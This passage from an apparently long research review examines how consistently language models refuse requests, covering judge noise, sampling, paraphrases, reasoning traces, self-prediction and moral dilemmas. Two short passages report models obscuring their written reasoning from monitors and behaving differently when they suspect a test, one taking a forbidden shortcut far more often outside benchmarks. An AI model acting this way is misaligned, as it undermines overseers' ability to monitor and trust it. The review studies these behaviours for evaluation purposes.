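A flip rate based on 20 responses magnifies small labelling errors. If a judge mislabelled 1% of responses at random, about 18% of requests would show a flip even if the model refused every time, because $1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$. The judge would have to mislabel at least five of the 20 responses to make such a request unstable by Larsen's definition, which would almost never happen at that error rate. The 7–12% of requests that were unstable are therefore better evidence of divided decisions than the 18–28% that had a flip.

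Real judges' errors, however, cluster on ambiguous responses. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined an evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute that runs its judge at the provider's default temperature of 1. On some borderline items, the judge's verdicts on the same material split almost evenly over 20 runs. Even with greedy decoding, one or two of seven borderline items received different verdicts across runs. A judge like this could make a consistent model look unstable. If the model always quoted four lines with a warning, and the judge called this "partial" half the time and "comply" the other half, the index would be 0.5.

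In Larsen's study, Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled pairs of identical responses at the same default temperature. Its two labels differed for 0.44% of the pairs from Llama 3.1 and 3.61% of the pairs from Qwen 2.5, so a low error rate on one model's responses doesn't guarantee a low rate on another's.

The flip rate also depended on the judge. When Larsen had a larger Llama model label the responses from Llama 3.1, the flip rate rose from 27.3% to 32%. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of responses from the two models they both labelled. In most disagreements, the Llama judge called the response a refusal and Haiku called it partial or compliant. Keeping only the responses on which the judges agreed reduced the flip rate for these models from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against treating the difference as the amount of judge noise. The filter may also remove real variation, since a model that wavers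 will often produce responses that are hard to label, and it keeps any errors that both judges make.

Hardware is a smaller source of noise. Servers process requests in batches, and the contents of a batch can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Each addition involves rounding, so a different order produces slightly different token scores. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the response continues from a different word. In the repeated greedy runs of *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), only 12–58% of responses were identical from one run to another. But the verdict changed in just 1.0–4.3% of cases, and the changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out.

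*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, measured how many of these changes are real. The first experiment compared the same prompts under different batch conditions, using greedy decoding and three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Automatic scoring found changed labels in 0.51% of safety tests and 0.14% of general ability tests. A reviewer then read 63 of the apparent flips and judged only 17 to be real. The other 73% were scoring errors, such as a reworded refusal that the software failed to recognise. The corrected flip rate was about 0.16%, but this depends on a single reviewer's judgement.

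Kadadekar also reran 55 of the apparent flips on the same type of hardware. With standard software, 22 flipped again, but none did with software that gives the same results regardless of how requests are batched. In a broader comparison of 15 models, between 0% and 2.39% of safety decisions flipped, and these decisions were no more likely to change than answers to ability questions. Models whose wording changed more often between batches also tended to have more flips, with a correlation of 0.91.

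These figures are well below the 7.8% that Larsen found at temperature 0, but Larsen used larger models, three labels and five runs per request. Scoring errors may also explain some of the gap, since Kadadekar found many of them. Sampling probably caused most of the increase in Larsen's flip rate from 7.8% to 19.4% at higher temperatures, because there is no obvious reason for hardware or judge noise to grow that fast with temperature. An evaluator can estimate the remaining noise by having the judge score identical responses several times and by using software that is unaffected by batching.

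### What a few samples can miss

Noise can make a settled decision look divided, but too few samples have the opposite effect. Five responses from a model that refuses 90% of the time will all agree 59% of the time:

| True refusal rate | All 5 responses agree | All 10 agree | All 20 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |

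To have a 95% chance of seeing a model comply at least once, an evaluator would need 29 responses if the model refuses 90% of the time and 299 if it refuses 99% of the time. Even 20 refusals out of 20 are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a compliance rate of up to 14% and a decision entropy of up to 0.58 bits. Some requests that never flipped in Larsen's study would probably have done so with more repetitions.

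Finding a model's usual decision takes far fewer samples than measuring how much its decisions vary. Larsen compared the majority label of small samples with that of the full set of 20 responses by Llama 3.1. A single response gave the same label for 92.5% of requests, three responses for 95.1% and ten for 97.8%. At a fixed temperature, a single response matched the majority of five for 98.7% of requests at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These percentages measure how well a small sample reproduces the majority label of a larger one, which is itself only an estimate of the model's behaviour, so they don't show that three responses are enough to measure entropy.

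Tests that take only a few responses per prompt can also hide differences between models. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave several models about 90 safety and security prompts. One test took three responses per prompt at temperature 0, and another took more responses at temperatures up to 0.8. Some models with similar scores on the first test had substantially different failure rates on the second. Broadwater counted both harmful answers and incoherent text as failures, so a higher failure rate doesn't always mean that a model was less consistent about whether to refuse.

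### Rewording the request

Repeating a request word for word measures only the variation caused by random sampling. It misses the instability of a model that always refuses one wording and always accepts another, because the model's choice to refuse or accept has zero entropy for each wording.

In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) tested whether nine models would refuse some phrasings of a request and answer others. They took 2,000 harmless requests that resemble risky ones and generated five paraphrases of each. They then removed paraphrases that had drifted too far from the original or barely differed from it, which left about 10,000 prompts. Each model answered at temperature 0, and software labelled a response as a refusal if it contained phrases such as "sorry" or "can't".

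For each refused prompt, the researchers found the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted. They scored each pair for confusion based on differences in the tokens' meanings, the probabilities the model assigned to those tokens, and how predictable each prompt was under the model. They classed a refusal as severely confused if its average score was at least 0.75.

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but 40.9% of Mistral's refusals counted as severely confused, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. Anonto and colleagues conclude that two models can refuse equally often but differ greatly in how consistently they treat similar requests. However, the 0.75 threshold for severe confusion exaggerates the contrast. The average scores were 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen, and each model's scores varied little, so the threshold was close to Mistral's average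 and well above almost all of Qwen's scores.

The score is also hard to interpret. It rises as two prompts become more different, so a high score could mean that a model contradicted itself or that it had accepted nothing very close to the refused prompt. The five comparison prompts came from everything the model had accepted, not just from paraphrases of the same request. Some paraphrases also softened or hardened key words, which can change how risky a request is.

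Anonto and colleagues report that refusals of low-risk prompts were more often confused than refusals of high-risk ones, which would make contradictions most common where a refusal had the least justification. But their breakdown gives little support for this. Among prompts that shared few characters with the original, 27.8% of refusals were confused for high-risk prompts and 27.3% for low-risk ones. The rate was 59.4% for low-risk prompts that shared more characters with the original, so the difference may come from the wording instead of the risk. The three groups were also small, with about 18, 11 and 32 refusals respectively.

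A more direct test would sample each wording in one set of paraphrases many times. The mutual information between wording and decision would then measure how much the wording affects the decision, apart from chance. Anonto and colleagues took one response per wording at temperature 0, so their results cannot separate the effect of wording from chance. A prompt that the model would refuse 51% of the time under sampling can look like a firm refusal, and a trivial rewording that lowers the figure to 49% can look like a reversal.

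### Where reasoning settles a refusal

When a model answers immediately, its first few words largely determine whether it refuses. Howard and colleagues could often predict a refusal from the model's hidden state before it had produced any words. Reasoning models first write out a chain of thought, or reasoning trace, so the decision can form at many points before the answer begins.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) measured how much a model's answers to the same request vary overall and how much they vary when the reasoning trace is held fixed. They gave four open models 2,446 harmful or borderline requests. Each model produced five traces per request at temperature 0.6, then five answers from each trace. A judge model scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (specific and convincing compliance). The researchers compared the standard deviation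 of all the scores for a request with the average standard deviation among answers that shared a trace.

| Model | Across all answers | Among answers from one trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The smaller numbers on the right suggest that the trace largely determines the decision, but some of the reduction would occur even if the trace had no effect. If just one of 25 answers complied, the standard deviation across all of them would be 0.20, while the average within the five groups would be 0.08 because only one group would contain any variation. This effect could account for much of the drop in the first three models. It is far too small to explain the drop in GPT-OSS-20B, where the answer was almost fixed once the trace was complete.

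Individual requests provide clearer evidence. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B was asked for instructions on identity theft, it always refused after three of its traces and always complied after the other two. The decision entropy is 0.97 bits overall and zero within each trace, as in the earlier example of five decided models. If traces had no effect on the decision, five unanimous groups of five answers would occur in about one in a million evenly split requests. Yamaguchi and colleagues found at least 32 requests of roughly this kind in each of the two models they studied further.

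To find where these decisions formed, the researchers cut each trace after its first sentence, its second and so on, and had the model write ten new continuations from each cut. If the continuations still divided between refusing and complying, the text up to that point had not settled the decision. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the division often disappeared after the first sentence. When the model wrote 15 more continuations from each of two opening sentences with almost the same meaning, one opening could lead to refusal every time and the other to compliance nearly every time. The same openings had broadly similar effects on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained to imitate the same larger model. In GPT-OSS-20B, the division shrank gradually over the whole trace.

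These two patterns suggest different causes. The requests that Yamaguchi and colleagues list for the DeepSeek model include identity theft and a fake news story meant to cause panic. Most rules would clearly forbid both, and a trivial difference in the opening sentence decided the outcome, so the model seems to have failed to apply a clear rule. DeepSeek documented no training specifically for safety in this model. OpenAI, by contrast, trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about written safety policies. The listed requests that it sometimes refused and sometimes answered include a social media post calling for a ban on surrogacy and a description of someone using a discriminatory term. A model could reasonably answer both, so these splits could come from gaps in the policies or from competing readings of them.

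That contrast rests on three listed requests per model. The two models also differ in both size and training, so the study can't establish which difference matters. But the method could help diagnose split decisions. If the traces show that the model cites different rules when it refuses than when it complies, or interprets the same rule differently, a developer learns which passage to clarify. If the traces differ only in an arbitrary opening phrase, clearer rules are unlikely to help.

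This diagnosis depends on visible reasoning, which is becoming less informative. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. Resampling such a model's reasoning trace could still locate the sentence after which its decision no longer changes, but the model might have reached that decision internally before writing the sentence.

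Frontier models also often suspect that they are being tested. In one AISI evaluation, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases. Such suspicion can change behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in 7% when the prompt stated that the task was part of a benchmark.

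If a model suspects that it is being tested, this could raise or lower the entropy of its responses to a repeated request. A model that suspects a test in every sample may refuse more consistently than it would with ordinary users. If it suspects a test in only some samples, it may refuse in some and comply in others because its beliefs about the situation differ, even if its values are settled. Evaluators can compare samples that mention a test with samples that don't, but this misses suspicions that the model leaves out of its visible reasoning.

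## Whether models can predict and calibrate their refusals

Repeating a request many times is slow, so an evaluator might ask the model whether it would refuse. Large models can usually predict this, but they are much less accurate on requests where their decisions vary. Even a perfect prediction would not show whether a model's values are settled, because a model can be very unsure whether a request is harmful and still have good reason to refuse it every time.

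### Three meanings of calibrated refusal

Calibration is agreement between probabilities and how often the predicted thing happens. Researchers apply the idea to refusals in three different senses.

A model's refusals can be calibrated in three senses. First, the model may predict its own refusals. If it gives a 70% chance of refusing each of 100 requests, it should refuse about 70, which researchers can check against its later behaviour. Second, it may decline factual questions it would probably get wrong, which researchers can check against the correct answers. Third, it may refuse according to the chance and severity of harm. This third sense has no complete answer key, because someone must decide how bad it is to grant a harmful request compared with refusing a harmless one.

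A model that predicts its refusals accurately may still refuse requests it should answer. For example, a model that refuses every question about medication could predict its refusals perfectly, even though many of those questions are harmless.

The usual score for calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort predictions into bins by stated confidence, measure the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps:

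$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$ out of $n$ in total, $\bar p_b$ is their average confidence and $\bar y_b$ is the share that were correct. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions about its refusals, 60 with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. In the first group 48 (80%) are correct, and in the second 26 (65%) are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 5 points, so the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$.

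A model can have a low ECE without making useful predictions. If it complies with three quarters of requests, it could predict compliance with 75% confidence every time and have an ECE of zero, even though its predictions wouldn't distinguish the requests it refuses from those it complies with. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. For these reasons, some researchers prefer the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the prediction is correct, 0 if not). The model above would have a Brier score of 0.19, while a perfect predictor would score zero.

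### Predicting a refusal before making it

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested whether models can predict their own refusals, using 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, ranging from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Each request had two paraphrases. A model first read the request, predicted whether it would refuse, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a new context that did not include the prediction. Software classified the response, counting partial refusals as refusals.

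Gondil scored the predictions using signal detection theory, which separates two reasons for a wrong prediction. *Sensitivity* is how well the predictions separate the requests that the model goes on to refuse from those it answers. *Bias* is a general tendency to predict refusal, or compliance, whatever the request. If $H$ is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted and $F$ is the share of compliant responses for which it wrongly predicted refusal, then

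$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means better sensitivity, and a negative $c$ means a bias towards predicting refusal. Claude Sonnet 4's scores imply that it predicted about 98% of its refusals but also wrongly predicted refusal before 9% of its compliant responses. GPT-5.2 had about as many false alarms (8%) but predicted only 85% of its refusals, so its sensitivity was lower.

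| Model | Accuracy | $d'$ | $c$ | ECE | Error rate at confidence 5 | Error rate at lower confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | +0.33 | 0.017 | 1.7% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | −0.42 | 0.048 | 3.6% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | +0.18 | 0.095 | 10.2% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | −0.86 | 0.216 | 23.7% | 6% |

The last column is calculated from the reported accuracies and the share of predictions each model made at top confidence. The accuracies are less impressive than they look, because many requests were easy to predict. Claude Sonnet 4 complied about 74% of the time, so always predicting compliance would have been right about as often.

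Claude Sonnet 4.5's confidence ratings were informative. Its less confident predictions were wrong about twelve times as often as its most confident ones, so a developer could use the ratings to send doubtful cases to a person. GPT-5.2's ratings would help much less, since it gave the top rating to 87% of its predictions, including 80 of the 100 that were wrong. Llama was wrong more often when it was most confident. Its ECE is 0.216 if a rating of 5 means 100% and a rating of 4 means 80%.

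Llama's main fault was predicting refusals that didn't happen. How often it did this is unclear, because its sensitivity and bias imply a false-alarm rate of about 22%, while its accuracy on requests it consistently answered implies 31%. Its high sensitivity score may therefore be an overestimate.

The results also depend on the definition of a refusal. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's hardly changed. Gondil asked the models only whether they would refuse, without saying whether declining one part of a request and helping with another would count. An evaluator could avoid this ambiguity by asking the model to predict whether it would refuse, partly answer or comply.

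A model can predict its refusals accurately without special insight into its own values. Any model that knows which topics AI assistants tend to refuse could predict that another assistant will refuse to help build a bomb. Gondil didn't compare each model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it, which would have shown whether self-knowledge improves accuracy.

Accuracy varied by topic. The Claude models were 98.9–100% accurate on hate speech and least accurate on weapons. GPT-5.2 was only 82.2% accurate on hate speech. Gondil suggests that models predict their refusals best where safety policies address a topic explicitly, and that weapons are difficult because legitimate questions about history or chemistry overlap with harmful ones. Larsen explains steady refusals on self-harm in a similar way, but neither checked the explanation against the developers' rules.

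### Why almost no request looked evenly split

Models predicted their refusals much less accurately when they refused some variants of a request and answered others. Accuracy on these requests was 75–79% for the Claude models, 66–69% for GPT-5.2 and 56–67% for Llama. But at most one request per model had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and Gondil concludes that "model behavior is rarely truly ambiguous". If so, few sensitive requests would have high decision entropy, and unsettled values would seldom show up as an even split between refusing and answering.

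The experiment could hardly have produced any other result. With one original and two paraphrases, a model can refuse none, one, two or all three, so its refusal rate must be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and none of these lies between 40% and 60%. The paper doesn't link to its data, but its totals support this explanation. Three of the models made 900 predictions each, or three per request. GPT-5.2 had mixed decisions on 75 of 300 requests and a reported consistency of 75%, which fits if it made the same decision all three times on each of the other requests. Llama made 1,070 predictions because some requests had extra variants. The only request with a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, a question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 about chemical ratios in explosives, may have had a missing or additional response.

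If a model refuses a request exactly half the time, three independent responses will all agree in 25% of cases, and the request will look settled. In the other 75%, the measured refusal rate will be 33% or 67%. GPT-5.2's 75 mixed requests are therefore what 100 evenly split requests would produce on average, if the other 200 were completely settled. They could also come from 75 requests where the decision depended entirely on the wording, with no request evenly split. One response per wording isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

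The same limitation affects the fall in accuracy. By definition, the less common decision makes up a third of the responses to a mixed request, so someone who knew only which decision was more common could be right 67% of the time by always predicting it. GPT-5.2 did about as well as that. The Claude models did 8 to 12 points better, which suggests some ability to predict which wording would get the less common decision, although each made only about 100 predictions on mixed requests.

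Gondil also reports that GPT-5.2's sensitivity fell from 1.78 on requests it consistently answered to 0.51 on those it usually answered. This comparison doesn't work because sensitivity measures how predictions differ between refusals and compliant responses, and requests that the model always answered include no refusals. For these requests, Gondil's standard correction for extreme rates sets the share of refusals correctly predicted to 50%, whatever the model predicted. With the group's false-alarm rate of 3.6%, this gives a sensitivity of 1.8, almost exactly the reported figure.

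A better test would sample each wording at least 20 times and ask the model how many of those times it expects to refuse. Yes-or-no predictions are the wrong measure for requests that a model refuses only some of the time. If it refuses half the time at random, a yes-or-no prediction will be right only half the time in the long run, even if the model knows its refusal rate exactly. An accurate forecast of 50% would show that the model can report its decision entropy, so evaluators could skip much of the repeated sampling.

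### Declining for lack of knowledge

When a model declines because it can't answer reliably, researchers can check whether declining was correct. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues built *RefusalBench*, unrelated to the test of biological research requests with the same name described earlier, to study models that answer from supplied documents. They took questions that leading models could answer and added a defect to the question or the documents, such as two conflicting revenue figures or a missing name. Each defect came in three strengths. The model should still answer if the defect is mild, and otherwise decline and identify the problem.

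Of more than 30 models, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest rate of correct refusals when given one document, at 73.0%. A refusal counted as correct only if the model also gave the right reason. With several documents, Claude Sonnet 4's score fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached only 47.4%. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but declined more than 60% of those it should have answered. Larger models didn't perform better, and longer reasoning didn't help. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

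Claude Sonnet 4 was also much better calibrated when predicting its own refusals in Gondil's study (ECE 0.048) than in *RefusalBench* (ECE 0.286). The tasks and confidence scales differ, but the contrast suggests that a model can predict its own behavior well and still be poorly calibrated about whether that behavior is right.

Newer models vary widely in how well they state their confidence. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and reporting confidence honestly. Some questions asked for a particular word from a well-known book. Most refusals on these questions, largely from OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models, cited copyright. Anthropic's models and the newer Gemini models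 usually answered with low confidence instead. As with Larsen's copyright requests, some of these refusals may really have come from gaps in the model's memory.

One way to score this kind of refusal is to test whether models most often refuse the questions they would most often get wrong. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* proposes measuring this with the rank correlation between a model's chance of refusing a question and its chance of getting it wrong. A model that refuses at random would score zero, however often it refuses.

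In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had models answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with an option to decline. A model's confidence in its original answer strongly predicted whether it later declined. When the researchers altered one model's internal state to raise its confidence, it declined less often, and when they lowered its confidence, it declined more often. The models behaved as if they declined whenever their confidence fell below a threshold.

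A developer can also set the threshold deliberately. *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Oehri, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard rule of answering only if the expected loss from a wrong answer is below the penalty for declining. The developer tries several thresholds on questions with known answers and keeps the one that lets the model answer the most questions while holding errors to an agreed level, such as 5%. For value questions, the developer would first need agreed labels for which refusals were mistakes.

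### Why uncertainty need not split decisions

A similar threshold applies to harmful requests. Suppose that wrongly granting a request costs 4 and wrongly refusing one costs 1. If the chance of harm is $h$, granting has an expected cost of $4h$ and refusing has an expected cost of $1-h$. Refusing is better when

$$4h > 1-h, \quad \text{or} \quad h > 0.2$$

| Chance of harm | Uncertainty about harm | Expected cost of granting | Expected cost of refusing | Best decision |
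|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 bits | 0.20 | 0.95 | Always grant |
| 20% | 0.72 bits | 0.80 | 0.80 | Either |
| 50% | 1 bit | 2.00 | 0.50 | Always refuse |
| 95% | 0.29 bits | 3.80 | 0.05 | Always refuse |

A model that estimates a 50% chance of harm is maximally uncertain about the outcome, but it should still refuse every time, which gives a decision entropy of zero. If it refused only half the time, to match the chance of harm, its average loss would rise from 0.50 to 1.25. Random refusals are also easy to get around, because a user who sends the same request five times has a 97% chance of getting an answer at least once.

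Anthropic's constitution, by Askell and colleagues, encourages Claude to reason in a similar way, by imagining that 1,000 different users send the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. It says Claude should decline some tasks even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. In the cost model, a threshold of 1 in 1,000 means that wrongly granting the request is 999 times as bad as wrongly refusing it. Other tasks are acceptable even if most of the users mean ill, because the possible harm is low or the benefit to the other users is high. The constitution lists factors that affect these costs, such as severity and whether the information is freely available, but it doesn't assign them numbers, and it leaves thresholds between these extremes to Claude's judgement.

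The model may have options besides granting and refusing, such as asking the user a question. If asking carries a loss of 0.3 and reliably reveals whether the request is harmful, it is the best choice when the chance of harm is between 7.5% and 70%. A model that estimates a 50% chance of harm should then ask every time, and its decision entropy will still be zero if the evaluator counts asking as a separate decision.

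Models don't always follow such a rule, even when they are told the payoffs. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, told six models from 2024 how many points they would gain or lose on multiple-choice questions. In one condition a wrong answer lost a point and a right answer earned nothing, so declining was always best. The models declined only 6–42% of a set of graduate-level science questions. When the researchers offered the same payoffs as a plain gamble, with no question to answer, the models declined 93–99% of the time. They could weigh the payoffs, but often failed to when they also had a problem to solve. Using separate prompts for answering, estimating confidence and weighing the payoffs improved most scores when penalties for wrong answers were high. Newer models may need less help, but when a model answers on some runs and declines on others, the cause can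 still be a failure to apply a settled rule.

### What a split decision could still reveal

Under the cost rule, high decision entropy is most likely near the threshold, which may be far from the point where the model is most uncertain about harm. Kumaran and colleagues modelled the decision to decline as a gradual change around a threshold, and refusals might work the same way. For example, a model with a threshold of 20% might refuse 12% of the time when the chance of harm is 10%, 50% of the time when it is 20%, 88% of the time when it is 30%, and 99.8% of the time when it is 50%. Its decision entropy would peak at 1 bit at the threshold and fall to 0.03 bits at a 50% chance of harm, where its uncertainty about harm is greatest.

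A split close to the threshold does little damage on average, because granting and refusing have almost the same expected value. Users may still find it unfair if the model treats identical requests differently. Splits that occur when the chance of harm is far from the threshold are more revealing, and they have at least two possible causes.

When a model refuses a request in half its samples, the split may reveal that it hasn't settled how to weigh wrongly granting the request against wrongly refusing it. It might put the chance of harm at 50% in every sample, but treat wrongly granting the request as four times as bad in half of them and wrongly refusing it as four times as bad in the rest. The threshold for refusal would then alternate between 20% and 80%, and the model would refuse half the time. The same split could also occur with fixed weights if the model's estimate of harm changes.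 For example, the model might assume the user is a curious student in half the samples and a criminal in the others, and put the chance of harm at 5% and 60% respectively. If the threshold lies between those estimates, the model would again refuse half the time, even though its values stayed the same.

An evaluator could try to tell these cases apart by stating the chance of harm in the prompt, for instance that half of the people who send this message misuse the answer. If the split disappears, the model's estimates were probably the source. If it remains, the model either weighs the downsides inconsistently or fails to act on them. The evaluator could also vary the stated chance from 1% to 99% and sample many responses at each level. The stated chance at which the model refuses half the time would be an estimate of its threshold, and a steep change around that level would show that it applies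 the threshold consistently.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related test, which asked 44 open models whether using a tool would improve a physical situation. The results suggest that a model's threshold for approving an action is separate from its sensitivity, meaning its ability to judge the case. Of two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, one was too reluctant to approve an action and the other too ready. The researchers could also shift a model's threshold without significantly changing its sensitivity. But the models responded mainly to whether the evidence favoured acting, and hardly at all to how strong it was, so refusals might not track a stated chance of harm smoothly either. Some models that seemed reluctant to act were biased towards the word "No", so a test of refusals should also include questions to which "No" means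 granting the request.

Instructions can move the threshold for real refusals. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts (standing instructions from the developer or operator). All 13 refused more readily when the prompt emphasised refusing unsafe requests than when it emphasised answering. The prompts had a smaller and less consistent effect on the models' ability to tell safe from unsafe requests. At a typical sensitivity of 2.4, the average shift in threshold would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%.

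More specific prompts also made the models more likely to refuse but did not reliably improve their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. This may be partly because the most specific prompts added a default for uncertain cases, such as refusing when unsure. Even so, a new instruction that lowers the threshold for refusal can turn a divided decision into a steady refusal, which reduces entropy, even if the model is no better at recognising which requests are harmful. An evaluator who uses entropy to judge whether a clearer rule has worked would therefore also have to check whether refusals of similar but harmless requests had risen.

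## How divided models are on moral dilemmas, compared with people

When a model is unsure about a request, it can refuse. A moral dilemma with two bad options has no such default, so it tests more directly what happens when a model's values conflict. In 2023, most language models were divided on hard dilemmas. Later models usually favour one answer, often more strongly than people do as a group. But the two kinds of spread are hard to compare, because a group can be divided when its members disagree, while a single model's answers vary for other reasons.

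### Clear and ambiguous dilemmas in 2023

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested 28 models on short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In 687 clear scenarios, one action was plainly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian instead of accelerating. In 680 ambiguous scenarios, both actions had a serious drawback. In one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die.

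The researchers asked each question in six ways, using three templates, each with the two actions in both orders. At temperature 1, they took ten samples of each wording for the ambiguous scenarios and five for the clear ones. They then averaged the choices over the six wordings and computed the decision entropy, which they call marginal action entropy. By the identity introduced earlier, this entropy equals the average entropy within a wording plus the mutual information between wording and decision. A model that always picks the first action listed has zero entropy within each wording but a total of 1 bit, all of it from the order of the options.

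In the clear scenarios, most models reliably chose the better action, but the smallest models did not. Three small OpenAI models answered each wording of a question consistently, but their answers changed from one wording to another. Small models from Google and BigScience gave mixed answers to every wording.

On the ambiguous scenarios, most models were highly uncertain, as the researchers had expected, but seven were not, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The entropy of these seven averaged 0.7 bits, which Scherrer and colleagues describe as roughly an 80–20 split. But a model would also average 0.7 bits if it were evenly divided on 70% of the scenarios and completely decided on the rest.

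Four of these models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also tended to prefer the same actions, with correlations of at least 0.75 between each pair. All four preferred to refuse the mother's request. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences gave the models leanings that carried over to ambiguous cases, but they did not test this.

The survey has two limits as a measure of moral uncertainty. The researchers wrote or reviewed the ambiguous scenarios themselves and did not measure how people divide on them. They also recorded a 50–50 split whenever a model gave no valid answer to a question template, so a model that consistently declined to choose would look maximally undecided. They reduced this problem by telling models not to decline.

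### Later models lean more firmly

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 302 of the ambiguous scenarios. In each scenario, one action breaks a moral rule such as "do not kill" or "do not deceive". For 19 of the models, the median probability of choosing that action was below 50%. Newer models from most developers tended to choose it less than a quarter of the time, but adding context made nearly all the models more likely to break the rule.

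A 25% chance of choosing one of the two options still gives 0.81 bits of entropy, so a model can lean clearly toward the other without having settled on it. The direction of the leaning suggests that the model may simply have learned to avoid whichever option breaks a rule. Such a model will look decided on all these dilemmas, whether or not it has weighed the two sides.

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios. They classified the answers to each scenario as mostly keeping the rule, mostly breaking it, or ambiguous (40–60% chose to break it). The best-matching model from each of six developers got the same classification as the people on 35–65% of scenarios.

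A larger comparison shows the difference in spread more directly. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) compares 23 frontier models with more than 1,200 people on each of ten dilemmas that set one value against another, such as honesty against equity. The majority view among people had 52% to 74% support, depending on the dilemma. On seven of the dilemmas, 87% to 99% of model answers agreed with that view. On the other three, most model answers went against it.

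The model figures pool answers from all 23 models. A pool with 87% agreement has an entropy of 0.56 bits, and the average entropy within a model cannot be higher than that. The models therefore largely agreed with one another, and individual models were also fairly decided. But the comparison includes only people and trials with consistent answers, which removes some of the variation.

A newer model can give more varied answers than an older one. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) applies the entropy measure from Scherrer and colleagues to four models, which had to take a clear stance. All four were generally consistent, but OpenAI's reasoning model o3 varied more than the older GPT-4o.

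*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. Of 21 representative models, 11 had less varied values than the population of any country in the survey. The researchers also report that values become more concentrated from one model generation to the next, but their figures are mixed. Dispersion rose from 0.099 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.150 for GPT-5, and was 0.480 for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures cover 625 different scenarios, so they reflect both random sampling and the effects of context.

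### Choosing who gets a kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave language models dilemmas that earlier researchers had put to people. Two patients need the only available kidney, and they differ in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. Each model answered the same 14 questions 60 times at temperature 1.

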